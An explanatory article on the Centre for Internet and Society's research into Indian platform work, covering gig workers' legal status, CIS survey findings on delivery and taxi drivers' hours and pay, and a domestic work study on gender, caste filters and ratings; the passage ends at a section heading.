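# The Centre for Internet and Society's research on platform work, gender and digital labour in India

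## What is the Centre for Internet and Society, and why does it study platform work?

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) is a non-profit research organisation in Bengaluru, India. Its staff study how the internet and digital technology affect people's rights, and they comment on Indian law and policy in fields such as privacy, copyright and telecommunications. In 2018 CIS started a labour research group that studies people who get work through apps, mainly taxi drivers, delivery workers and domestic workers.

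CIS registered as a society on 4 July 2008, according to *Centre for Internet and Society* from The Sunil Abraham Project, an archive about one of CIS's founders. Abraham, an engineer, ran the organisation until mid-2019. In a concept note from its first month, CIS criticised existing internet policy organisations, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States, for taking an American and European perspective. It proposed a research institution that would start from conditions in the developing world. A decade later, its labour researchers criticised the study of app-based work for much the same reason.

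### The labour group and its present state

CIS has not publicly named a head of labour research. None appears on the group's website, Centre for Internet and Society's *Platform Work*, or in the June 2024 staff list by Krishna, *CIS Team*. That list has Tanveer Hasan A K as executive director and includes several researchers on platform labour, among them Chetna V M and Chiara Furtado. Aayush Rathi, a lawyer, and Ambika Tandon, who trained in media studies, led the biggest projects. They ran the study of domestic work, Centre for Internet and Society's *Platforms, Power, and Politics*, and then the Labour Futures project with Amber Sinha. By June 2024 Tandon was a non-resident fellow and Rathi was no longer on the staff list, though both contributed to publications later that year.

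The group does not appear to have published anything in 2026. The newest post on the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) blog is a brief by Chetna V M and Furtado on social protection for platform workers, dated 31 May 2025. Before that, on 9 April 2025, CIS halted its programme supporting Wikipedia and related projects in Indian languages. *India cuts off the Wikimedia Foundation's funding of the "Access to Knowledge" program* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2025) attributed the halt to India's restrictions on foreign funding for non-profits. The Sunil Abraham Project reports that a notice on CIS's website gave 1 May 2025 as the end of all programme work and cited regulatory changes. The labour studies also relied on foreign grants, so the same restrictions probably explain why the group appears to have stopped publishing.

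### Platform work, from log-in to payment

Platform work is paid work that people find through an app or website, or that a company assigns or supervises through one. Indian law uses the terms "platform worker" and "gig worker", and it calls a company that connects customers with workers an aggregator.

*India's gig economy* (Krishnan, 2026) describes one such worker, Raju Kumar, a 27-year-old who delivers food in New Delhi for Zomato, a large Indian ordering platform. He works close to ten hours a day. In a typical delivery job on a platform like this, the worker logs in and the app registers his location and availability. When someone orders dinner, the company's software offers the job to a worker, often one near the restaurant, who has a short time to accept. Refusing too many offers lowers his acceptance rate, which on some platforms reduces his chance of a bonus. He uses his own motorbike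 and pays for the fuel. He collects the food from the restaurant and takes it to the customer while the app tracks his position. The customer pays the company and may rate him. The company credits a fee to his account and pays it out later, with a bonus if he has reached a target.

He doesn't need to speak to a manager at any point. Software assigned him the job, set its price, tracked him across the city and recorded a score. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, monitor, rate or discipline work. The most severe penalty is deactivation, in which the company blocks a worker's account, temporarily or permanently, so that he can get no more jobs. Workers see little of how these systems operate because companies treat their algorithms as confidential. One speaker in The Tribune's *CeRAI calls for human centric AI in gig work*, a news report on an Indian study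 of these systems, doubted that workers think of them as AI: "for them it's the platform."

The CIS studies also use the terms "informal work" and "platformisation". Informal work is work without an enforceable contract, social insurance or effective protection from labour law. A cook does informal work if her employer pays her in cash and can dismiss her with a phone call. Platformisation is the entry of digital platforms into an existing trade and the changes that follow. Domestic work is a good example, because households hired cooks and cleaners by word of mouth and through placement agencies long before they could use an app.

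### Partners under the law

Platform companies generally do not treat delivery workers as employees. Chetna V M and Furtado, whose brief appears in the Centre for Internet and Society's *RAW Main* feed, write that the companies prefer to call them "partners" and "micro-entrepreneurs". A Hindustan Times editorial, *Gig work, beyond the livelihoods argument* (2026), adds "captains" and "contractors", and accuses the companies of choosing such words to escape regulation. Defenders of these terms usually argue that workers decide when to log in and may work for a rival the next day. Critics reply that people who cannot set their own prices or conditions are hardly running a business. Rathi and Tandon reached the same conclusion about on-demand platforms, which sell services such as cleaning by the task or hour and control how workers do the job. They called the arrangement a misclassified employment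 relationship.

India's Code on Social Security, 2020 defines a gig worker as someone who earns outside the traditional employer–employee relationship. Its definition of social security, which Taxmann's *Govt. Enforces PF* (2025) reproduces, lists gig workers and platform workers separately from employees. The Code therefore recognises that the state should protect delivery workers, but does not class them as employees.

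Accounts conflict on when the Code took effect, partly because the government brought it in in stages. Some provisions on employees' pensions started on 3 May 2023, though SCC Times (2025) misprints the year as 2025 in one place, under a heading that has it right. The provisions for gig and platform workers came into force on 21 November 2025, when the Ministry of Labour and Employment (2025) commenced sections 1 to 14 and 17 to 141, among others, through notification S.O. 5319(E) in the Gazette of India. The ministry corrected that notification on 19 December 2025, but in May 2026 it issued rules under the Code, so the correction cannot have undone the commencement.

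Workers' benefits depend largely on schemes that the government has to design. As PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Karnataka Platform based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Bill* explains, the Code empowers the central government to set up a fund and frame schemes, with a national board to recommend and monitor them. The government's Press Information Bureau lists life and disability cover, health and maternity benefits, pensions, accident insurance and crèches. Aggregators pay 1–2% of turnover into the fund, capped at 5% of what they pay their workers, according to Outlook Business' *Gig Workers Secured Under New Labour Codes*. For example, if a company has a turnover of 1,000 million rupees and pays its workers 300 million, a 2% levy would be 20 million, but the cap reduces it to 15 million.

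The 2026 rules add a qualifying period of at least 90 days with one aggregator in the preceding financial year, or 120 days across several, according to LatestLaws' *Ministry of Labour and Employment notifies rules under the four labour codes*. Someone who delivered for one company on 80 days and for another on 30 would miss both thresholds. The rules also require aggregators to send workers' details to eShram, the government's online register of informal workers. The ministry set a deadline of 21 June 2026 for aggregators to connect to it, according to DLA Piper's *India mandates aggregator onboarding to eShram portal to expand social security*.

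None of this gives delivery workers an employee's claim to a minimum wage, paid leave or protection against dismissal. In *Between recognition and protection*, a comment on the reform, the advocate Swaroop (2026) called the recognition a milestone but its promise incomplete. She noted that gig workers held a nationwide strike on 1 January 2026, weeks after the Code took effect. Chetna V M and Furtado had gone further the year before, arguing that the design of India's social protection schemes helps to deny platform workers legal recognition as employees.

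### If most work is already informal

It is harder to tell in India than in Britain or the United States whether employee status would help the delivery worker much. Gupta, Jadhav and colleagues (2022) discuss this question in the introduction to *Studying Platform Work in Mumbai & New Delhi*, a report by CIS and Azim Premji University.

Much of the earlier research on platform work came from North America and Western Europe. Scholars there compared platform work with the standard full-time job and saw a loss, because it offered flexible hours and quick earnings but none of the benefits. They argued that if a company controls the work as an employer would, the law should treat it as an employer, and the worker should get sick pay, maternity leave, health benefits and possibly a minimum wage. Gupta and colleagues cite a landmark British case in which, they say, the court recognised platform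 workers as employees. If they mean the UK Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on Uber drivers, the court actually found the drivers to be "workers", a middle category with a minimum wage and paid holiday but without an employee's full rights.

In India, a person who joins a platform may never have had a standard job to lose. Compared with the informal work around it, platform work has some features of formal employment. Gupta and colleagues mention formal contracts, links to the financial system and a limited ability to appeal against unfair practices. They doubt that reclassification would bring Indian workers the benefits or higher pay that campaigners elsewhere expect. They add that formalisation for its own sake may not be possible, and may not be a full answer in a country where many young people have no job or one that does not fit their skills.

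This doubt rests on reasoning rather than data, because India has had no mass reclassification of platform workers that would let researchers compare those who became employees with those who did not. Not everyone at CIS shares it. In the domestic work study, Rathi and Tandon recommended that governments treat on-demand companies as employers. They also recommended certain protections for all workers whatever their status, including social security, collective bargaining, equal pay and a ban on discrimination. The second recommendation partly answers the doubt, because a delivery worker could be insured without first proving he was an employee. Enforcement would still be a problem, as it already is for informal workers under much of Indian labour law.

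Gupta and colleagues also wanted research to look beyond earnings and company rules to the workers as city dwellers with a gender, a caste and a class, and with their own ideas of money, safety and respect. When the Centre for Internet and Society announced Labour Futures, its team similarly criticised the word "Uberisation". They argued that researchers who take the taxi app as their model end up with a picture of platform work centred on men and technology, and miss trades such as domestic work. The team also complained that platform companies rarely publish data, so even the size of the workforce was unknown. They expected systematic figures to lead to better policy.

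### Research from the workers' side

CIS describes its labour research as feminist and worker-centred. In the domestic work study, this meant using standpoint theory, which holds that research should begin from the lived experience of people at the margins, because they see things that people higher up do not. The researchers also considered intersectionality, the way gender, caste, class, religion and migration combine in one person's life. They examined their own position too. Rathi and Tandon described themselves as high-income and Savarna (from the more privileged Hindu castes), whereas most domestic workers are poor women from oppressed castes and indigenous communities.

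The team brought in the Domestic Workers' Rights Union as co-researchers. Four of its office holders joined the team, and union activists conducted the worker interviews in Bengaluru. One of them, Radha Keerthana, changed how the team asked about caste. She suggested replacing the direct question about discrimination with questions about whether an employer kept separate utensils for the worker or made her use a different lift. Workers can answer these easily, and an outsider might not have thought to ask them.

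It is fair to object that a union organiser has a stake in what workers complain about, and that workers may tell her what they think she wants to hear. CIS also takes sides in public. Its researchers Rathi, Mahuli and Tandon (2019) commented on a draft of the Code in *Comments to the Code on Social Security, 2019*. A year later CIS, alongside the All India Gig Workers Union and other unions, endorsed a joint submission on the draft rules, IT for Change's *Inputs to the public consultation on the draft Code on Social Security* (2020). When workers and companies gave conflicting accounts in the domestic work study, the researchers say they privileged the workers' "messy lived experiences" over the companies' "sanitised" version, so a company could reasonably ask what evidence would have changed the researchers' minds.

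The Centre for Internet and Society argues that all researchers work from some position, never "from nowhere", and that the view treated as objective is usually that of the dominant group. Its team also interviewed companies and government officials, and considered their accounts alongside the workers'.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a researcher without a union partner would be neutral, especially in an industry where companies control most of the data. It does not address ordinary bias in who gets interviewed and how questions are worded. Readers have to check each study for that bias by looking at how the researchers found their respondents and whether they reported results that were awkward for their own side. The domestic work study reported at least one such result, that pay on platforms matched or slightly exceeded pay elsewhere.

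### The main studies

Most of these details come from the *Featured* list of the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS). The list includes the union surveys because CIS published or supported them, though it did not run them.

- 2019–21: domestic and care work, with the Domestic Workers' Rights Union. Funder: the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital rights groups, through its Feminist Internet Research Network.
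- July–November 2019: a survey of Ola and Uber drivers' health and safety by the Indian Federation of App-based Transport Workers and the International Transport Workers' Federation. CIS helped to produce and publish the report.
- 2020: a study of app-based workers during the Covid-19 lockdown by the same two federations, with partial support from CIS.
- November 2020: Sameet Panda's fieldwork on digital welfare systems in Odisha, part of a CIS project on gender, welfare and surveillance. Funder: Privacy International, a British charity.
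- 2021–22: the Labour Futures surveys of taxi and delivery workers in Delhi, Mumbai, Guwahati and Lucknow, which Rathi, Sekharan and colleagues (2024), in *Platforming precarity*, published as data briefs. Funder: the Internet Society Foundation, with a project grant of 200,000 US dollars.
- May 2022: the report on fieldwork in Mumbai and Delhi by Gupta and colleagues. Funder: Azim Premji University.
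- August 2022: a case study of the home services company Urban Company by Divyansha Sehgal and Yatharth.
- April 2024: a report on gender-based abuse on short-video platforms by Sehgal and Lakshmi T. Nambiar, and an essay by Tandon and Rathi on apps that manage gated housing, in an anthology from the research institute Data & Society.
- May 2025: the brief on social protection by Chetna V M and Furtado.

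## What did CIS find about taxi drivers and delivery workers?

In the Labour Futures surveys of 2021–22, CIS found that taxi drivers and delivery workers worked very long weeks for low hourly pay. The median taxi driver worked 84 hours a week. In all four cities, at least half of the delivery workers earned less than the state minimum wage after CIS adjusted their pay to a standard 48-hour week. However, CIS's sample was not random, and newer surveys by other organisations found higher hourly pay.

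### How CIS found its respondents

CIS surveyed 1,048 workers in Delhi-NCR (the capital and the towns around it), Mumbai, Lucknow and Guwahati, including people who did the same jobs without an app, according to its *Workers’ experiences in app-based taxi and delivery sectors*. In a note on the survey's methods, Chetna V M, Furtado and Nishkala Sekhar counted 875 app-based workers, 779 of whom were still working for platforms. CIS's city briefs use only those 779 and leave out the offline workers, who would number about 173. That is a pity, because comparing app-based and offline drivers in the same city would show fairly directly whether the apps pay worse than the alternatives.

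There are no official statistics on this workforce, so the team had no list from which to draw a random sample. Instead, interviewers approached people at restaurants, delivery waiting points, office complexes, shopping centres and taxi parking areas, in different neighbourhoods and on different days and at different times. Respondents had to be adults with at least three months of platform work in the previous year. In Delhi and Mumbai, the team also phoned people whom the International Labour Organization had surveyed in 2019. Interviewers tried to recruit women but met very few, and nearly all the respondents were men.

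This way of recruiting favours people who work long hours, because someone logged in for 80 hours a week spends far more time at waiting points than someone logged in for 20. The three-month rule also excluded people who had tried the work for only a few weeks. Both probably help explain why at least 94% of respondents in every city had platform work as their main source of income.

### Hours, costs and commissions

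Taxi drivers reported working a median of 84 hours a week in each of the four cities. That is twelve hours a day, seven days a week, so many drivers may have given a round figure. Delivery workers reported medians of 60 hours in Delhi, 64 in Guwahati, and 65 in Mumbai and Lucknow.

CIS's initial findings put the overall median for delivery workers at 70 hours, while a later summary puts it at "over 60". Combining the city data cannot produce a median of 70, because at least half of the delivery workers in each city worked 65 hours or fewer. The higher figure must therefore come from a different set of respondents, an earlier version of the data or a different way of counting hours, but CIS has not explained which. The lower figure is safer because it agrees with the city briefs.

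Workers paid most of the costs of the job themselves. Average monthly expenses for taxi drivers ranged from 30,092 rupees in Lucknow to 36,967 in Guwahati. Delivery workers spent between 5,314 rupees in Guwahati and 6,763 in Delhi, mostly on fuel. Many taxi drivers were also in debt. Rathi and colleagues found that 81% of Lucknow drivers who owned their cars had borrowed to buy them, and repaid an average of 11,326 rupees a month. About 35% of the city's taxi drivers did not own a car. They rented one, paid the owner a commission, or drove for a fixed salary.

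Taxi platforms also took commissions of up to 30% of the fare in Mumbai and Lucknow and up to 35% in Delhi and Guwahati. National guidelines from 2020 set a limit of 20%. CIS also cites a 20% cap in Assam, Guwahati's state, but those rules date from 2022, after the Guwahati interviews in December 2021.

Guwahati had a local alternative, PeIndia, which was the main platform for 35% of the taxi drivers there. Rathi and colleagues report that it charged a flat 118 rupees on any day when a driver earned more than 500 rupees. A driver who took 2,000 rupees in fares would pay 118 rupees (about 6%), compared with 500 rupees at a 25% commission.

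### What an hour's work paid

In its initial findings, CIS reported median net earnings of 3,800 rupees for delivery workers and 5,000 for taxi drivers, but did not state the period. These figures must be weekly, because a monthly median of 3,800 rupees would be barely above the lowest monthly earnings in any of the city briefs, which were 3,248 rupees for a part-time delivery worker in Lucknow. The briefs calculate monthly earnings by multiplying weekly earnings by 4.33.

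Scaling both figures to a 48-hour week gives:

- Delivery: 3,800 × 48 ÷ 70 ≈ 2,606 rupees a week, or about 54 rupees an hour
- Taxi: 5,000 × 48 ÷ 84 ≈ 2,857 rupees a week, or about 60 rupees an hour

That is roughly 11,280 rupees a month for delivery and 12,370 for taxis. These are approximations, because the worker with the median pay is not necessarily the one with the median hours. CIS made the adjustment worker by worker, and Rathi and colleagues reported monthly medians in Mumbai of 11,877 rupees for delivery and 14,846 for taxis. In Lucknow the medians were 10,243 and 13,535. The approximation is therefore close enough for delivery but probably understates taxi pay. The delivery estimate also depends on the doubtful 70-hour figure, and using 65 hours instead raises it to about 12,150 rupees a month.

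CIS wrote in the initial findings that these earnings fell short of "national minimum wage standards", but gave no amount. In the city briefs, it used each state's minimum wage for semi-skilled workers and its own estimate of a living wage, which is what a household needs for a decent life.

| City | Respondents (delivery / taxi) | Minimum wage, rupees a month | Share below it (delivery / taxi) | Living wage, rupees a month | Share below it (delivery / taxi) |
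|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi-NCR | 106 / 53 | 18,187 | 87% / 69% | 24,100 | 97% / 92% |
| Mumbai | 160 / 35 | 12,650 | 59% / 31% | 16,886 | 84% / 80% |
| Guwahati | 107 / 111 | 10,744 | 63% / 23% | 14,639 | 89% / 48% |
| Lucknow | 108 / 99 | 10,102 | 50% / 36% | 13,764 | 76% / 51% |

Delhi looks by far the worst, at least partly because its minimum wage is so much higher. A delivery worker who earned 13,000 rupees for a 48-hour week would be above the minimum in Mumbai and far below it in Delhi. CIS also applied Delhi's minimum wage to the whole capital region, although some of its towns are in Uttar Pradesh, where the minimum was 10,102 rupees.

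The living wage has a similar weakness, because CIS based it on each state's legal minimum wage rather than on local rents and food prices. India has no official living wage, so CIS started from a minimum wage that a government expert committee had recommended. It updated that wage for inflation, then added a housing allowance, 5% for savings and an amount for social security contributions. The result was about a third higher than the updated wage, so CIS raised each state's legal minimum by the same proportion.

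The Mumbai taxi figures are the least reliable in the table because they come from only 35 drivers. In a random sample of that size, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true share could be from 67% to 93%. For Mumbai's 160 delivery workers, the margin would be about 6 points. These margins cover only sampling error, not bias from where the interviewers looked for workers. CIS had reached 70 Mumbai taxi drivers, but half of them had left platform work. The drivers who stayed may have been better paid, or they may have had car loans to pay off.

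The pay was still poor for the hours worked. All the earnings figures are net of fuel, vehicle rent, loan instalments and insurance. This is the right way to measure what a worker can spend, though loan instalments also go towards a car he can later sell. A delivery worker earning the median 3,800 rupees a week took home about 16,450 rupees a month, which was more than the minimum wage everywhere except Delhi, but he had to work far more than 48 hours a week to earn it.

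It is harder to say whether these workers were better off before. CIS describes the move from salaried jobs to platforms as a step into more informal work, and 71% of its Mumbai taxi drivers had previously been salaried. But it counted anyone on a monthly wage as salaried, even without a written contract, so many of those drivers may already have been informal workers. Two-thirds of the Mumbai drivers said they had joined for better pay.

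### Insurance, risks and complaints

Delivery workers were much more likely than taxi drivers to have insurance from a platform. Among delivery workers, accident cover ranged from 41% in Lucknow to 72% in Guwahati, and health cover from 14% in Guwahati to 44% in Mumbai. Fewer than 10% of taxi drivers had either kind, except in Delhi, where 11% had accident cover. The figure for taxi drivers' accident insurance in CIS's initial findings is higher, at 28%, probably because it includes policies from outside the platform.

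Having insurance did not always help. Two Zomato workers in Mumbai said that an accident claim required extensive photographs, including one of the worker wearing a helmet at the time of the accident. Sumit, a Swiggy worker in Guwahati (CIS changed the names), had health cover of 500,000 rupees but preferred free government hospitals because he found the claims process too difficult.

Around 75% of workers in Mumbai and Lucknow felt at risk from dangers such as assault, theft, bad roads and harsh weather, as did 84% in Delhi and 90% in Guwahati. Some had also lost money. Rathi and colleagues describe Sanjay, an Amazon delivery worker in Delhi, who paid the company nearly 20,000 rupees after someone stole his bag and the parcels in it.

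Most workers knew how to complain, but the outcomes varied widely by city. Among taxi drivers who complained, 23% in Lucknow got no resolution, compared with 38% in Guwahati, 50% in Delhi and about three-quarters in Mumbai. For delivery workers the range was narrower, from 19% in Delhi to about a third in Mumbai. The Mumbai taxi figure is based on only about 26 drivers. CIS also seems to have used a stricter measure for it, counting only favourable outcomes, whereas in Lucknow it counted any resolution.

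### The field studies in Mumbai and Delhi

For the 2022 report by CIS and Azim Premji University, Gupta and colleagues drew on four studies of taxi drivers and food delivery workers. The field researchers studied workers' conversations and daily routines, and how workers dealt with customers, the police and the app. The researchers also wanted to know why workers chose particular phones, scooters and friends, choices they thought economic calculation could not fully explain.

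Simiran Lalvani studied food delivery in Mumbai, and Sarah Zia studied app-based taxis in Delhi. According to the team's summary on the CASTAC blog, run by anthropologists of technology, Lalvani examined how kinship ties among male and female delivery workers affected their ability to survive and succeed in the job. Zia wrote about the uncertainty that the platforms' algorithms created for drivers.

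A survey with fixed answers would probably miss the kinship ties, some of which appear in the open-ended answers to CIS's own survey. In Guwahati, Ankit paid his uncle 10,000 rupees a month to rent a car. Ashish paid 12,000 a month towards his uncle's car loan, on the understanding that the car would eventually be his. Both drivers count as non-owners in the statistics, though Ashish was buying his car. The field studies can explain how such arrangements work, but can't show how common they are.

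### Newer surveys

IDinsight, a research organisation, studied motorbike and scooter delivery drivers in 2024 with support from the Gates Foundation. It says it worked with one unnamed platform and surveyed 2,547 active drivers by phone, sampled from the company's records. IDinsight (2026), a set of slides on its wider research, lists small and unrepresentative samples among the common faults of earlier studies, a criticism that also fits the CIS surveys. The 2024 sample is much better in this respect, although it covers only one company.

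IDR, an Indian website on development, reports that drivers earned an average of 170 rupees an hour before costs and about 115 after fuel, maintenance and repairs. That average includes drivers who log in only when high demand raises rates. Those who worked close to full time, through both busy and quiet periods, netted about 75 rupees an hour. IDinsight put pay for casual urban labour at about 62 rupees an hour.

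Waiting time could explain much of the gap between 75 rupees an hour and the 54 from the CIS survey. Drivers told IDinsight that they worked many more hours than the platform recorded, because the company counted only time on an assigned order. IDR does not state which count of hours the 75 rupees is based on. If it is the company's, a driver who was out for 70 hours but had only 50 recorded, to use hypothetical numbers, would earn about 54 rupees an hour (75 × 50 ÷ 70). Prices also rose between the two surveys.

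*Platform Work: Evidence from Drivers in India, Indonesia, and Kenya* reports a similar finding about hours. Drivers took home more per month than people in casual or low-skilled jobs, but mainly because they worked much longer hours. Their net hourly pay was about the same or lower.

The most favourable figures come from Redseer, a consultancy that advises platforms and investors as well as policymakers. It surveyed 2,250 workers and interviewed another 250 in depth. Its report *India Gig Workers 2026* (2026) gives average pay as 138 rupees an hour, against 54 in comparable informal jobs. People Matters, an employment news site, describes the 138 rupees as net income, but Redseer does not specify in its summary which costs it deducted or whether the hours include waiting. The average also covers taxi and home services workers. Like IDinsight's 115 rupees, it may be high because it includes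 people who work only at the best-paid times.

Redseer's figure for average net earnings, about 32,000 rupees a month, doesn't fit its description of the workforce. The figure apparently allows for most people working part-time, but Redseer describes the typical worker as active for five hours a day, three days a week. At 138 rupees an hour, that comes to about 9,000 rupees a month. Earning 32,000 would take more than 50 hours a week.

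Redseer and CIS also seem to disagree about who does this work. Redseer's full report, *India Gig Internet Workforce* (Bhatnagar and Khetan, 2026), puts more than 90% of workers at under 40 hours a week and the average worker at about three months a year. IDinsight also found that just over three-quarters of drivers worked less than full-time. But Redseer and CIS could both be right. Suppose nine people each work 15 hours a week for three months, and a tenth person works 60 hours a week all year. Nine of the ten are part-timers, but the tenth works nearly two-thirds of the total hours. A survey of everyone who has used the app will mostly reach the part-timers, while an interviewer at a waiting point will usually meet the full-time worker.

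Official figures on monthly pay are less favourable than Redseer's. India's Economic Survey, which the government presented to Parliament in January 2026, reported that about 40% of gig workers earn less than 15,000 rupees a month, according to Free Press Journal's *Economic Survey 2025-26 Flags Low Earnings For 40% Gig Workers* (2026). The survey recommended minimum earnings per hour or per task, including pay for waiting time.

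Janpahal, a labour rights organisation, and the Gig Workers Association released a survey of 1,000 workers in ten cities in September 2026. The reported results cover safety, not pay, so they cannot settle the argument about earnings. According to Business Standard's *Platform workers face high occupational risks, limited protection* (2026), 62.2% of the workers had no health insurance and 44.2% had no accident insurance. More than 80% of those who had tried to make an accident claim found it difficult, much as CIS's respondents had four years earlier. Almost 60% of the workers had received no safety training from their platforms.

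Redseer, by contrast, considers gig workers' welfare coverage broadly comparable to that of salaried employees in formal jobs. It includes platform benefits and insurance schemes, and may be counting cover that workers are entitled to but do not know they have. Janpahal is a campaigning organisation with an interest in the result, but its figures at least describe what workers reported having.

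## What did CIS find about women's work, surveillance and online abuse?

CIS found that domestic workers who got jobs through platforms earned the same as other domestic workers or slightly more. On-demand cleaning paid the most per hour, but almost all the cleaners were men. Many platforms let employers sort workers by religion or home region, and one let them sort by caste. In an earlier study of CCTV in Delhi, most women wanted more cameras, although police officers told CIS that the cameras prevented little or no crime. CIS has published much less about online abuse.

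### Who took part in the domestic work study

Rathi and Tandon's *Platforms, Power, & Politics* reports on 65 interviews from June to November 2019, mainly in Delhi and Bengaluru. Of these, 41 were with workers, 29 of whom had registered with a platform at some point. The rest were with companies (17), unions (four) and government officials (three).

The appendix covers only 32 of the workers, 22 women and ten men. Eleven of the women used on-demand platforms, eight used online job boards and three used digital placement agencies. Three is too few to support general claims about working through these agencies, but the companies' accounts help explain how the agencies operate.

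Platform workers were hard to find. The Domestic Workers' Rights Union asked its members in Bengaluru how they had got their jobs, but the Delhi unions had not heard of the platforms. The researchers had more success asking companies for contacts, although only two companies sought the workers' consent first. Managers can leave out workers who complain, and workers may be guarded with someone their manager has sent. For platforms that did not take part, the researchers paid to see workers' profiles or booked a cleaning. They hired two cleaners and invited them to an interview only after paying them.

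The union also helped with workers who were afraid to talk. Seema, a cleaner and cook in Bengaluru, feared that placement agencies she had worked with would hear what she said. According to the Centre for Internet and Society, she agreed to talk after the researchers explained the project to her daughter. She described wage theft and bonded labour. The platform she had joined had done neither, but it had not found her any work. Zeenathunnisa, one of the union researchers, later helped her replace identity documents that an agency had taken by force.

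The published evidence on caste comes mainly from the division of tasks, the search filters and individual remarks. Rathi and Tandon did not publish the answers to the union's questions about separate utensils and lifts, and 12 of the 32 workers in the appendix did not disclose their caste.

### Three types of platform

Earlier research had divided domestic work platforms into marketplaces, which are online job boards, and on-demand platforms. Rathi and Tandon added a third type, the digital placement agency, which uses a database to do the job of a traditional agency.

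| | Marketplace | Digital placement agency | On-demand platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Short jobs and regular posts | Regular posts | Short cleaning jobs |
| Matching | Software makes a shortlist, and the employer interviews and hires | Staff, or sometimes software, choose workers | Software offers a job, and the worker accepts or declines |
| Pay | The worker names a wage, and some sites set a minimum | The company sets a wage close to the market rate | The company sets the price |
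| Charges | The employer pays 100–500 rupees | The employer pays 5,000–10,000 rupees, once or monthly | The company takes a commission and may charge for equipment or a deposit |
| Control after hiring | Usually none | Managers handle problems and send replacements | Tracking, ratings and penalties for cancelling |

Marketplaces and placement agencies recruited many workers in person. Company representatives visited slums where domestic workers lived, typed in their details and photocopied their identity cards. Many of the workers never heard from the company again. Jyoti, in Delhi, said that only one of the 200 women who registered got a call. Savitri, in Bengaluru, got one offer in six months, and it was in Mumbai, in another state. Every company in the study said it had more workers than it needed, which gives customers a wide choice but leaves most of the workers waiting for jobs.

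Experienced domestic workers still preferred to find jobs by word of mouth, which was more likely to get them work near home. Platforms were more useful to women who were new to the trade and knew nobody in it. Reema, who had separated from her husband and needed money for her daughter's surgery, asked friends about work for months before she searched online and found a job through a marketplace.

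Digital placement agencies compared well with traditional offline ones. The offline agencies often brought women from villages to cities where they knew no one, and charged them fees. The digital agencies registered as companies, charged employers instead and placed women who already lived in the city. Rathi and Tandon found no evidence of trafficking by digital platforms. Annapurnamma, who worked through an agency in Bengaluru, said employers didn't listen to workers who came on their own. Even so, none of the workers placed by an agency or a marketplace had a written work arrangement.

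Several of the companies have closed since 2019, particularly during the pandemic. Urban Company had tried on-demand cooking and care before the study and dropped them because customers wanted a regular worker. It later started a 15-minute domestic help service, which The Quint reported on, so on-demand platforms no longer sell only specialised cleaning.

### What the work paid

Rathi and Tandon give few wage figures, and none for workers outside platforms, so readers can't check how much more the platform workers earned. On marketplaces, pay was about the same as for jobs found by word of mouth. Some sites blocked employers from entering a wage below the legal minimum, but the companies generally didn't know what employers actually paid.

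On-demand cleaners earned more per hour. Rathi and Tandon attribute this to the marketing of "deep cleaning" as a skilled service, different from a domestic worker's daily cleaning. Their source for the higher rate is CIS's own report of a consultation, not a wage survey.

Companies advertised monthly pay of around 30,000 rupees without deducting the cost of travel and equipment. They also took a deposit of up to 4,500–5,000 rupees, which was at least a third of most workers' monthly wages, so most workers must have earned no more than about 15,000 rupees, half the advertised amount. Two companies, Cleanpro and Broomberg, employed their cleaners on starting salaries of 12,000–14,000 rupees and contributed to their social security. A cleaner there may have been better off than one with a higher hourly rate and no insurance.

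Rathi and Tandon put the typical commission at 20–30% "or more" of what customers paid in one passage and 20–70% in another. A worker would keep 800 rupees of a 1,000-rupee booking at the lowest rate and 300 at the highest.

Platforms did help with two old problems. Domestic workers often have no proof of what an employer has paid them, and a union organiser in Delhi said bank payments would settle disputes over pay. On-demand companies also had fixed lists of tasks, so a cleaner could refuse unpaid extras. Prabhu, in Bengaluru, phoned the company when a customer asked for extra work. This worked only where managers answered the phone, mostly at smaller companies.

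### Why the best-paid cleaners were men

Women do most of the cleaning in traditional domestic work, yet nearly all the on-demand cleaners in the study were men. One reason was that on-demand cleaners need a smartphone all day to accept jobs, find addresses and check payments, and many of the women shared a family phone that a man controlled. Marketplace workers only have to answer a call. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Tandon mentions one who registered with her landlady's number. CrewOnJobs, the only on-demand company in the study with women cleaners, also managed workers by phone call and text message. This single example suggests that other on-demand companies could have hired women if they had wanted to.

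Some managers gave safety as the reason for not hiring women as cleaners. One in Delhi said his company could not guarantee women's safety in so many strangers' homes, "so we don't hire any women cleaners". This is not very convincing, because Urban Company was already sending women to strangers' homes to give beauty treatments. Beauty workers tended to come from middle-income families and were more likely to have their own phones.

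Vacuum cleaners and chemicals made deep cleaning seem like technical work for men, and some cleaners insisted they were not domestic workers. When one large company added bathroom cleaning to the job, some cleaners objected because they thought only people of a lower caste should do it.

The pay comparison is therefore partly a comparison between men and women. It does not show that a woman who cleaned houses could earn more by joining an on-demand platform, because most of these platforms had no women cleaners.

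Elsewhere, platforms kept the usual division of labour. Women from oppressed castes and indigenous communities were more likely to clean and wash dishes, and women did most of the child and elder care. Rathi and Tandon write that men and women of all castes were equally represented in cooking, which is surprising because they also describe upper-caste households that reject cooks from oppressed castes as impure. The study included few workers, so the claim about cooking needs better evidence.

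### Filters and ratings

Most marketplaces and digital placement agencies let employers filter workers by characteristics such as gender, age, language, religion and home region. One site, Bookmyhousemaids, also included caste. Tandon writes that the team reviewed more than 20 platforms of these two types and that all of them had demographic filters. The full report says "most", which is more likely to be right, because the founder of one agency, a former labour rights activist, refused to offer such choices.

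Filters make it easier for employers to choose workers by caste and religion, as they did long before there were apps. An employer who ticks "Hindu" never sees a Muslim cook's profile and doesn't have to turn her away, as an employer hiring by word of mouth would, and she never learns why nobody called. Managers said they were only meeting demand. Rathi and Tandon found "Hindu" among the top searches on one large agency's site, but they did not measure how often employers used the filters or how many jobs workers lost as a result.

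Ratings can have a similar effect after a worker is hired. If a customer gives a cleaner a low score because of his caste, the software treats it as a judgement of his cleaning and may offer him fewer jobs. None of the workers knew how platforms calculated their ratings, and some on marketplaces did not know they were rated. On-demand companies suspended workers whose ratings fell below a threshold, typically around 80%. Santhosh, in Delhi, said customers threatened to give workers low ratings unless they did extra work.

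As evidence that prejudice affects ratings, Rathi and Tandon cite American research that found ratings correlated with race and gender. To test this in India, researchers would need the companies' ratings data and the workers' caste, religion and gender.

### Urban Company and control over hours

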